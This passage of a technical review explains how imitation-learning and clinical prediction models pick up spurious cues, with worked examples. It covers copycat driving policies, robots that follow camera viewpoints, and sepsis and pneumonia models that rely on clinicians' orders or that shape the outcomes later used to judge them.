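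The prediction error, which Wang and colleagues call perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrator's action. If the logarithms are natural, the first two rows correspond to typical probabilities of 37% without the recent path and 43% with it. The policy with the recent path therefore predicted the demonstrator better, but it drove about half as far between interventions. Results varied widely between runs (the 6.49 collisions have a spread of 5.72), but adding the recent path improved prediction and worsened driving with both versions of the plan. These 2019 results come from networks that were small by current standards, and they do not measure the failure rate of cars now on the road.

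### Cars that stay stopped

Speed can act as the same kind of cue. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) described this as the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. In a recording of a one-minute wait at a red light, at ten frames a second, the car is stationary in all 600 frames, and the right action is to stay put in all but the last. A policy can get nearly all of these frames right by associating zero speed with no acceleration, without using the traffic light. Once such a policy has stopped the car for any reason, the zero speed leads it to keep the car stopped.

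The team trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving and counted the trips that failed because the car stood still and never tried to move. The share of these failures rose with more training data. In most conditions, the policies trained on 10 hours drove best overall. All the recordings came from one small simulated town, so the extra hours contained many more waits and little that was new.

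The policy needed the speed reading because it could not determine from one image whether to speed up or slow down. To make the policy depend less on the reading, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the image-processing part of the network to estimate the car's speed from the scene. In an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In moderate traffic, the rate rose from 54% to 56%, a change no larger than the variation between runs. Even with this training, some cars still stopped and did not start again.

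A year later, in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave a more general account of the problem and named it the copycat problem. They expect it wherever the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the policy can infer the previous action from its inputs, often from just two successive video frames. On recorded driving, a policy that repeats the previous action at a red light is wrong only at the moment the light turns green, but if that policy controls the car, the car will never move off.

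They looked for this habit in six simulated robots. For each robot, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine. They did this once with the demonstrator's actions and once with those of a cloned policy that received two successive observations. The clone was easier to predict in every case. For the simulated humanoid, the error in predicting the clone was less than a thirtieth of the error in predicting the demonstrator. The more predictable a clone was relative to its demonstrator, the worse it tended to perform. Some clones of a running robot never took a step, and a walking robot fell because its right knee stayed straight when it should have bent.

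Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) found in *GABRIL* that plain cloning was still vulnerable to this problem in Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, and they treated it as a continuing problem in simulated driving. To get evidence about the demonstrator's reasons, they recorded where people looked while playing or driving, then trained the network to focus on the same parts of the image. In the driving tests, this method's gain over plain cloning was 76% larger than that of the next best method. The approach assumes that demonstrators don't look at irrelevant things, which the researchers admit is not always true. They also had only 71 minutes of driving data.

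### Causal confusion or feedback?

Wang and colleagues had blamed their result on cloning's tendency to fit the demonstrator's data too closely, and had not mentioned causes. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, went further and argued that the causal diagnosis is mistaken. They agree that the failures happen. But in the dashboard example the pedestrian is in the picture, so the policy receives everything the driver reacted to. For the complete input $s$,

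$$P(a \mid do(s)) = P(a \mid s).$$

The light seemed informative only because the calculation left out the pedestrian. When a pedestrian is ahead, the driver brakes whether the light is on or off, and the recordings contain both cases. Since no confounder is hidden, a sufficiently flexible network with enough varied data would learn the right rule by ordinary cloning.

On this account, part of the trouble is that real networks always have some error, which is concentrated in rare moments such as the first frame of braking. The rest is distribution shift caused by feedback, as when late braking brought the car-following policy too close to the lorry.

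The argument holds only if the recordings separate the candidate causes. In the invented example, one frame a minute shows a pedestrian ahead with the light still off. If the light came on in the same frame as the pedal press, no such frame would exist, and the two rules would be indistinguishable however many similar recordings were collected. Spencer and colleagues state this requirement, but it is a strong one for data from competent drivers.

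Their advice depends on how hard the task is. If the network is capable of reproducing the demonstrator exactly, they recommend more data and a sufficiently broad class of policies. If it is not, and the learner will reach situations that the demonstrator never entered, someone has to supply the correct actions for those situations. They suspect that many practical tasks lie in between: the network is imperfect, but the demonstrator has at least occasionally been everywhere the learner will go. For these tasks they propose running the learner in a simulator to find out where it spends its time, then weighting each recorded situation by

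$$w(s) = \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{demonstrator}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of time spent in situation $s$. The human driver spends one frame a minute with a pedestrian ahead and the light off. A policy that fails to brake spends all 30 frames of the encounter there, so the recorded frame gets a weight of 30. Ignoring the pedestrian now costs as much in training as 30 ordinary errors, and the dashboard light stops being the cheaper rule.

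Their theorems limit how many errors each method adds to the demonstrator's. Let $T$ be the number of steps, $\epsilon$ the error rate in training and $C$ the largest weight any situation can have. Plain cloning adds at most $TC\epsilon$ errors, and weighted training adds at most $T\epsilon$ if the weights are exact. With 600 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand and $C = 30$, the limits are 18 errors and 0.6. This comparison favors the new method, because $\epsilon$ in the second limit is the error after weighting, which is harder to keep small.

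De Haan and colleagues recommend finding out which inputs the demonstrator uses and hiding the rest. They train one network to act with any subset of its inputs, run it in the task with different subsets, and keep the one that scores best. In the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of trial runs. In Pong, it discarded the printed number and kept the ball and paddles. In a second version, they ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most. Only this version needs the demonstrator's help, although Spencer and colleagues object that the method as a whole does. The first version needs a score for each trial run, which the weighting method does not.

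The experiments do not settle which diagnosis is better. Spencer and colleagues found that, with 25 demonstrations, plain cloning came close to the demonstrator on most of the standard simulated tasks. They also repeated some experiments in which others had found cloning weak, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks. This suggests that poor training exaggerated some of the earlier failures. Because cloning did so well on the standard tasks, their own method had almost no room to improve on it there, so their case for that method is mainly mathematical. Codevilla and colleagues' finding that more data made cars stop more often does not clearly count against Spencer and colleagues, who ask for varied data, because the town in that study offered little variety.

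An engineer's choice of remedy depends more on the input than on the diagnosis. Covering the dashboard light does a policy no harm, but the policy needs the car's speed. Hiding the speed would replace one fault with another, so weighting or closed-loop practice is better. Wen and colleagues faced the same problem with the previous action, which is a bad guide on its own but shares useful information with the correct next action. Their training method therefore removes only the information in the previous action that the next one does not share.

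Both sides agree that variables missing from the data altogether are a separate problem. Spencer and colleagues accept that a truly hidden confounder would cause failures even with unlimited data. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also separates hidden confounders from visible cues such as the dashboard light. If the driver reacted to a horn that the camera did not record, covering part of the image cannot recover that information.

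### Robots that follow the camera angle

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found that vision-language-action models often did not follow the instructions they were given. In a simulator, they told three models to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead. The models had trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. The spoon task came from one laboratory's collection and the can task from another's, and the models presumably chose what to do based on how the scene looked.

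The cause lies in how such pools come together. Each laboratory films a few tasks from a few camera positions, so the viewpoint reveals the collection, and the collection narrows down the task. For two collections that share no viewpoints and no tasks, Xing and colleagues measure the link between task and viewpoint on a scale from 0 to 1 as

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{D + 4},$$

where $D$ is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the collections, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each, $D = 0$ and the link is complete. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, $D = 8$ and the link falls to one third. Even then, the viewpoint still rules out all the tasks in the other collection. More variety makes this clue a smaller part of what the model has to learn, but only overlap between the collections removes it.

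An experiment with a real robot arm supports the point about overlap. The team fine-tuned π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, on one task filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave the robot the instruction for one task but set the camera to the other task's viewpoint, it tended to perform the task that matched the camera position.

| Training data | Tendency to do the wrong task (0 to 1) | Success with swapped viewpoints |
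|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With artificial images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |
| With a third object, filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |

The third object appeared in neither test instruction, but recordings of it from both positions were enough to stop the model from treating the camera angle as a sign of the task. In simulation, adding viewpoints that tasks did not share made another model rely more on the camera angle. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten in this way, the model's success rate with swapped viewpoints dropped to zero.

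Larger benchmarks confirm that the camera matters, but their results on instructions are harder to interpret. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes seven aspects of simulated tasks, including the camera, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, succeeded in 0.8% of trials with a moved camera and 23.0% with changed wording. A version with improved fine-tuning succeeded in 56.4% and 79.5%. A high score for changed wording is ambiguous because a robot that ignores its instruction will also be unaffected by rephrasing. Xing and colleagues' test avoids this ambiguity by making the viewpoint and the instruction point to different tasks.

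Newer models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all seven kinds of change and 91.2% for changed wording, but notes that its method does not by itself solve the problem of moved cameras. General-purpose models may depend less on the viewpoint. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) chose one task from the same benchmark, putting a mug in a microwave, because a leading robot model, π0.5, did badly on it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.8% of trials of that task with altered camera positions and starting poses.

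### A correction that cancels the original

Guo and colleagues were mainly concerned with robots that almost succeed at a task. For example, a large model moves a plug to the socket but arrives a few millimetres to one side, and an operator takes over to finish the job. Retraining the large model after every such episode is slow. It would be quicker to leave it unchanged and train a small module that adds a correction to its output.

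Let $a_b$ be the action that the base model intends and $a_h$ the action that the human operator takes instead. The module should learn the difference,

$$\Delta^* = a_h - a_b,$$

and the robot then carries out $a_b + \Delta$. It seems natural to let the module see $a_b$, since that is what it has to correct. Guo and colleagues prove that this turns the task into something else. For any output $\Delta$, the module's error is

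$$\Delta - \Delta^* = (a_b + \Delta) - a_h,$$

which is exactly the error of a policy that imitates the operator from scratch with the output $a_b + \Delta$. Because the module knows $a_b$, it can turn any such policy into a correction by subtracting $a_b$, and any correction into a policy by adding it. The two training problems therefore have the same solutions.

Suppose the socket is at 50 millimetres. In one attempt the base model's target is 47 and the operator moves to 50, so the module should output a correction of 3. In another the target is 52, so the correction is −2. A module that receives the base model's target can satisfy both with the rule "50 minus the target". Adding the target back then cancels it out, and the robot goes to 50 whatever the target was. The small module now has to find the socket by itself from the camera images, after training on a handful of corrections,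 in exactly the situations where the larger base model failed.

To address this, Guo and colleagues withhold $a_b$ from the module and give it the images, the robot's position and only the length of the intended movement. They tested this in a simulated task in which the robot places a soft pad on a target.

| System | Success rate | Overlap of pad and target |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
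| With a module that sees the base action | 40.0% | 50.9% |
| With a module that does not | 95.0% | 80.4% |

The gap between the two modules is large. The evidence that the first module was worse than no module is weaker, because there were few trials and the average overlap improved.

The theorem shows only that the two problems share their solutions. It doesn't establish Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the confusion is inevitable and that no amount of data removes it, because a policy that imitates the operator may still make good use of the base model's suggestion. With unlimited data and a large enough module, even cancelling the base action would do no harm, because the policy would still copy the operator accurately. The damage comes from a small module and few examples, much as Spencer and colleagues would predict. Withholding $a_b$ makes cancellation harder than learning a small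 correction, but not impossible, because the base model computes its action largely from the same images and a powerful module could work it out again.

The real-world test used a robot arm and three kinds of plug, with ten trials for each. The base model, π0.5, had trained on five hours of demonstrations and succeeded in 10.0% of trials. After two hours of human work on corrections, the rate was 53.3%, or 16 successes in 30. Retraining the whole model with the same corrections gave 20.0%, or 6 successes, and a method based on reinforcement learning gave 3.3%. The difference between 16 and 6 successes is unlikely to be due to chance.

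This comparison supports the complete system, which also adjusts for the operator's slower pace and learns which camera to rely on. It does not show how much withholding the base action helped, which the team tested only in simulation. The robot still failed in nearly half its attempts. Chen and colleagues' touch-sensing robot did much better on a similar set of insertions, so some of the remaining failures may be due to a variable that no camera records.

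## Medical predictions shaped by clinicians' own decisions

Clinicians' actions shape what a hospital model learns, even when the model predicts outcomes rather than copying those actions. Their treatments change the outcomes in the record, and their orders for tests and drugs often serve as inputs. A model can therefore rate a dangerous condition as harmless because doctors treat it well. It can also appear to predict an illness that a doctor has already noticed.

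### Asthma and death from pneumonia

In a mid-1990s project, researchers at several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. The researchers still decided against using the networks on patients, for reasons that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

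The project had also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. According to one rule, a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent patients with asthma home.

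Some invented figures show how the rule arises. Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma die under ordinary care and 8% under intensive care, and that 95% of them receive intensive care. The model's inputs describe the patient but leave out the care $c$ that followed, so the model learns the average

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = \sum_c P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, c)\,P(c \mid \text{asthma}) = 0.08 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.086.$$

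If 11% of the other patients die, asthma looks protective. The 8.6% figure is correct as long as hospitals treat asthma patients as before. If the model's score leads doctors to withhold intensive care from them, $P(c \mid \text{asthma})$ changes and their death rate rises to 20%. Caruana (2022), in the slides for a talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, therefore calls the pneumonia model a good one for health insurers but says it needs repair before it guides treatment.

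The researchers knew several ways to correct how the networks handled asthma, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care, and a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a more accurate kind of readable model. It has the form

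$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k),$$

where $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and each $f_j$ is a curve for one input, such as age. Only ten terms combine two inputs, so a doctor can inspect the whole model as 56 graphs. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, a much less readable method that averages many decision trees. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and an expert could delete it or redraw it. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risks. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may get care earlier and more aggressively.

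Doctors can spot the asthma error because they know that asthma is dangerous. A false pattern that seemed medically plausible would be easier to miss. Deleting the graph does not reveal the true risk either, because few asthmatic patients in the data went without intensive care.

### What a test order reveals

Another graph in the pneumonia model showed a lower risk for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Skipping the test does not itself lower a patient's risk, but doctors seldom order it for patients who look healthy, so a missing result gives the model indirect information about the doctor's judgment.

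A doctor's decision to order a test can be a strong clue to the diagnosis. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, studied emergency patients with and without sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors often check for sepsis by measuring lactate in the blood. In the training group, 99% of the patients with sepsis had a lactate test, compared with 49% of the others. A model that knew only whether each patient had been tested, and not the result, would have an AUROC of (0.99 + 0.51)/2 = 0.75. A model the team trained on age, sex and the first vital signs reached 0.78 on the same patients.

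An order for a lactate test results from the doctor's judgement, much as a dashboard brake light results from the driver's braking. The cases differ in that a doctor's suspicion is good evidence of illness, so a model that relies on it will often be right. But its warning will be of little use to the doctor who ordered the test.

The greater danger is to patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis. Prasad and colleagues describe a published algorithm, with an AUROC of at least 0.93, that replaced every missing value with −9,999. If no doctor had ordered a lactate test, the algorithm received an impossibly low lactate level, which could make the patient look safe. A doctor who saw the low risk score might then delay the test further. Prasad and colleagues call this an "awareness deadlock" and present it as a risk, but do not report a case in which it harmed someone.

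The researchers tried to keep clinicians' decisions from shaping the predictions by using only information that staff collect from nearly every patient on arrival. The resulting model had an AUROC of 0.77 on patients held back from training. A version with one item of medical history and three yes-or-no questions reached 0.83. Reviewers answered those questions from patients' charts, so nurses in a crowded emergency department might not achieve the same result.

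### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Many American hospitals use record software from Epic Systems. The software serves 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). It includes the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each hospital patient a regularly updated score from 0 to 100. Staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold that the hospital chooses.

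The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, and its inputs included antibiotics. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic trained the model to treat sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Clinicians' decisions therefore affected both the model's inputs and the outcome it learned to predict. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the university, using a different definition of sepsis, measured 0.63 in 2021.

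Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined how accurate the model was before clinicians had recognised the illness. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) as a sign of recognition. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

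The team represented each stay by its highest score up to a cut-off time. Suppose a patient's score is 4 until a doctor orders a blood culture, rises to 20 by the time the patient meets the sepsis criteria, and reaches 80 before discharge. The stay's score is 80 if the cut-off is discharge, 20 if it is when the patient meets the sepsis criteria, and 4 if it is when the doctor orders the culture. Michigan's alert threshold was 6, so with the last cut-off the model would have missed the patient.

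| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of recognition as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. Of the single kinds of order, excluding scores after a blood culture order lowered the AUROC most, to 0.53. Excluding scores after an order for fluids lowered it to 0.61. Doctors often order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so this fits the idea that the model's scores reflected their suspicion.

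But part of the drop comes from having less information about the patient early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. On this comparison, about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop would have happened anyway, and only the remaining 0.06 suggests reliance on orders. This split is rough because the two models also differ in other ways. For a hospital that wants an early warning, the Epic model's AUROC of 0.47 matters more than the reason for the drop.

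### What Epic changed in version 2

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* quotes the company as saying it had adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic also made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and began recommending that it be trained on each hospital's own data. The new model combines many small decision trees instead of adding up fixed weights.

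In February 2026, Wong, Currey and colleagues published *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Each system had tuned the model to its own records. The team first analyzed scores from before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, then scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The table also gives the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who went on to have sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases.

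| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians' first order | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Version 2's accuracy drops only slightly without the information from clinicians' orders. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from Kamran and colleagues, so the AUROC of 0.80 at Michigan is not directly comparable with Kamran's 0.47. But Wong and colleagues also ran the first version on the same patients, and it did worse at every site, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the sepsis criteria. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

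Most alerts are still false. At Michigan, about seven in eight flagged patients did not develop sepsis, and even in Oregon about three in four did not. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so one hospital cannot just adopt another's setting. Epic also advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if a standard blood count is not yet available. The model gives no reliable warning for patients who meet the sepsis criteria during that period. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients, so the AUROC figures leave out between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site.

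The definition of the outcome also still depends on clinicians' decisions. In this study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If the staff and the model both missed a case and nobody treated it, the study counted the model's prediction as correct. The alerts were live, so an alert could have prompted the orders that made a patient count as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

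Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem of live alerts by running version 2 on 198,494 encounters without showing clinicians the scores. The encounters were at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the northeastern United States. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. It did not fall when the team kept only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance before clinicians recognized sepsis did not decline significantly. The lactate result fits poorly with that conclusion, but a measure of the model's precision rose at the same time, so the filter may also have changed the mix of patients.

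The results by type of patient suggest another reason for caution. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission to the same hospital, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Much of the overall 0.89 therefore comes from distinguishing patients who were well enough to go home from those who were not, which emergency doctors already do.

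### Counting patients or counting predictions

Most of these results use one score per patient, but staff receive alerts throughout a stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, June 2026) compared evaluation per patient with evaluation per prediction. The study used 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston and a copy of version 2 not tuned to local records.

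When the team counted by patient, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. The team also counted by prediction, checking for every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The average AUROC by that count was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

A patient might set off a false alert on Monday, set off a correct one on Thursday afternoon, and meet the sepsis criteria that evening. The patient-level method takes the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, so it records a success and discards Monday's alert. For a patient without sepsis, it takes the highest score from the whole stay. These stays had a median length of under five hours, which left little time for a false alert. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this mix of time periods doesn't match any decision clinicians face.

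Hospitals often let staff mute alerts that seem wrong. In a simulation with eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early false alert, and the muting then suppressed a later, useful alert.

The figure of 0.62 probably does not apply everywhere. Wong and colleagues also counted by prediction and found 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour horizon, while Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight hours. Local tuning may explain part of the difference, but the method of averaging may explain more, because Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission. Most sepsis begins soon after arrival, so pooling all hours can raise a model's AUROC if it gives new arrivals higher scores. Calculating each hour separately prevents this.

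None of these measures shows whether the alerts help patients. In a randomised trial that preceded version 2, MetroHealth gave some emergency staff access to Epic's warnings. Their patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients under usual care. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the model did not speed up antibiotics. An alert might help without giving the doctor new information, for instance if it gets a pharmacist to act faster. Scoring only the predictions made before treatment shows how much the model adds to clinicians' knowledge, but a hospital needs a trial to find out whether using the model improves survival.

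### Signals in medical images

An engineer can remove antibiotic orders from a model's list of inputs, but can't remove a hidden variable from an X-ray in the same way. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two institutions. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Because of this difference, sorting the images by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.86.

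The networks could identify the hospital in more than 99.9% of cases. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image. A network trained on both collections reached 0.93 on new images from the same two hospitals but only 0.82 at a third. When the team resampled the data to make pneumonia equally common at both hospitals, performance no longer fell at the third. This suggests that the difference in pneumonia rates had led the networks to use the hospital as a clue.

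Treatment can be visible in an image too. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" come from patients who already have a tube. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) found that a network's AUROC for this condition was 0.94 for patients with a chest tube but only 0.77 for patients without one, who most need the diagnosis.

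Some signals in medical images escape experts even when they look for them. In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. The networks achieved an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99. Body mass index, one of the explanations the team tested, predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55. The networks still performed well on images filtered until people could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

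The experiment shows that the information is present in the images, but it does not prove that a network trained to find disease will use it. Still, if doctors have underdiagnosed a condition in one racial group, a network could learn to do the same, and a radiologist who checked the images would not see what it was responding to.

### When a prediction changes the treatment

Clinicians' decisions shape the records used to train a model. Once doctors act on the model's predictions, they also change the outcomes later used to judge it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients in this way while its measured accuracy improves.

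In their main example, which is hypothetical, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease, then decides to limit this burdensome treatment to those likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now withholding it from the patients whom it helped.

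In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. If everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-tumour group and 50 of the fast-tumour group are alive after six months. Without it, 60 of the slow-tumour group still survive, but only 30 of the fast-tumour group do. After the centre adopts the model and the fast-tumour group no longer receives radiotherapy, the total number of survivors falls from 110 to 90. The model's AUROC nevertheless rises from 0.55 to 0.65, because the gap in survival between the groups has widened. A manager who monitored only accuracy would conclude that the model was working well.

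Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after doctors begin to use it:

$$\text{AUROC}(\pi_f) \geq \text{AUROC}(\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the old treatment policy and $\pi_f$ is the policy that follows the model's predictions. They then work out when a change in AUROC indicates harm. Their proof covers a simple setting with two groups of patients, in which doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody and the mix of patients stays the same.

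| Patients who get treatment under the model | Policy before the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good outlook | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The same change in AUROC can therefore mean opposite things, depending on whom doctors treated before. Checking calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed rates, does not solve the problem. In this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has been useless for decisions. If it predicted 50% survival for fast tumours and 50% still survived after the centre stopped treating them, stopping treatment did not change the survival rate.

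Retraining a model on the outcomes of decisions it influenced can make the problem worse. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that reserves a scarce machine for oxygenating blood outside the body for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure, so they don't get the machine, and they die. The next version of the model learns from those deaths and predicts 0%. Even if the machine improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will have no record of it working for them because they never receive it.

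A model can look inaccurate because it works. In another example, a model warns that a patient's blood pressure will soon collapse, doctors give fluids and a steroid, and the collapse doesn't happen. The warning then appears in the record as a false alarm. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might switch it off because its effective warnings had been counted as errors.

Even a prediction that does not change the outcome can hinder learning. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which the patient died because doctors acted on the prediction, but would have died anyway. Nobody can tell such a death from one that treatment would have prevented. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a 2026 article, suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction.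 Those patients are informative but may be few, and doctors probably chose them for reasons missing from the record.

Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomly assigning whole wards or hospitals to work with or without the model, then comparing patient outcomes. This directly measures the effect of using the model, regardless of any change in its AUROC. Such trials can take several years, by which time the hospital's patients and treatments may have changed and the model may need retraining.

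## Treatment policies learned from incomplete hospital records

The sepsis models described so far estimate a risk and leave the treatment to the doctor. Reinforcement learning can use the same kind of records to produce a policy that recommends treatment. Because the records include outcomes, the learner can favour whatever treatment seems to have worked best, even if clinicians seldom chose it. This freedom makes a hidden confounder more dangerous than it is in imitation learning, which copies what clinicians did.

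### From patient files to recommended doses

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a later experiment with the AI Clinician, reports that the system learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, an open database from Boston hospitals.

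The designers cut each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted every block into one of 750 states, which are groups of similar measurements. Each of the 25 possible actions combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The reward depends on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. According to Komorowski, the return, which is the total reward from a stay, can range from −100 to +100.

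A program then counts what followed each action. If 200 patients in state 310 received a medium dose of vasopressor and little fluid, and 50 of them were in state 92 four hours later, the estimated probability of that move is 25%. From these probabilities, the program calculates the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr].$$

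Here $s'$ is the next state, $r(s')$ is any reward for reaching it, and $\gamma$ is 1 or slightly less, where a value below 1 gives later rewards slightly less weight. Once the patient has died or left, the future value is zero. The program starts with an arbitrary policy, calculates its values, chooses the action with the highest value in each state, and repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing.

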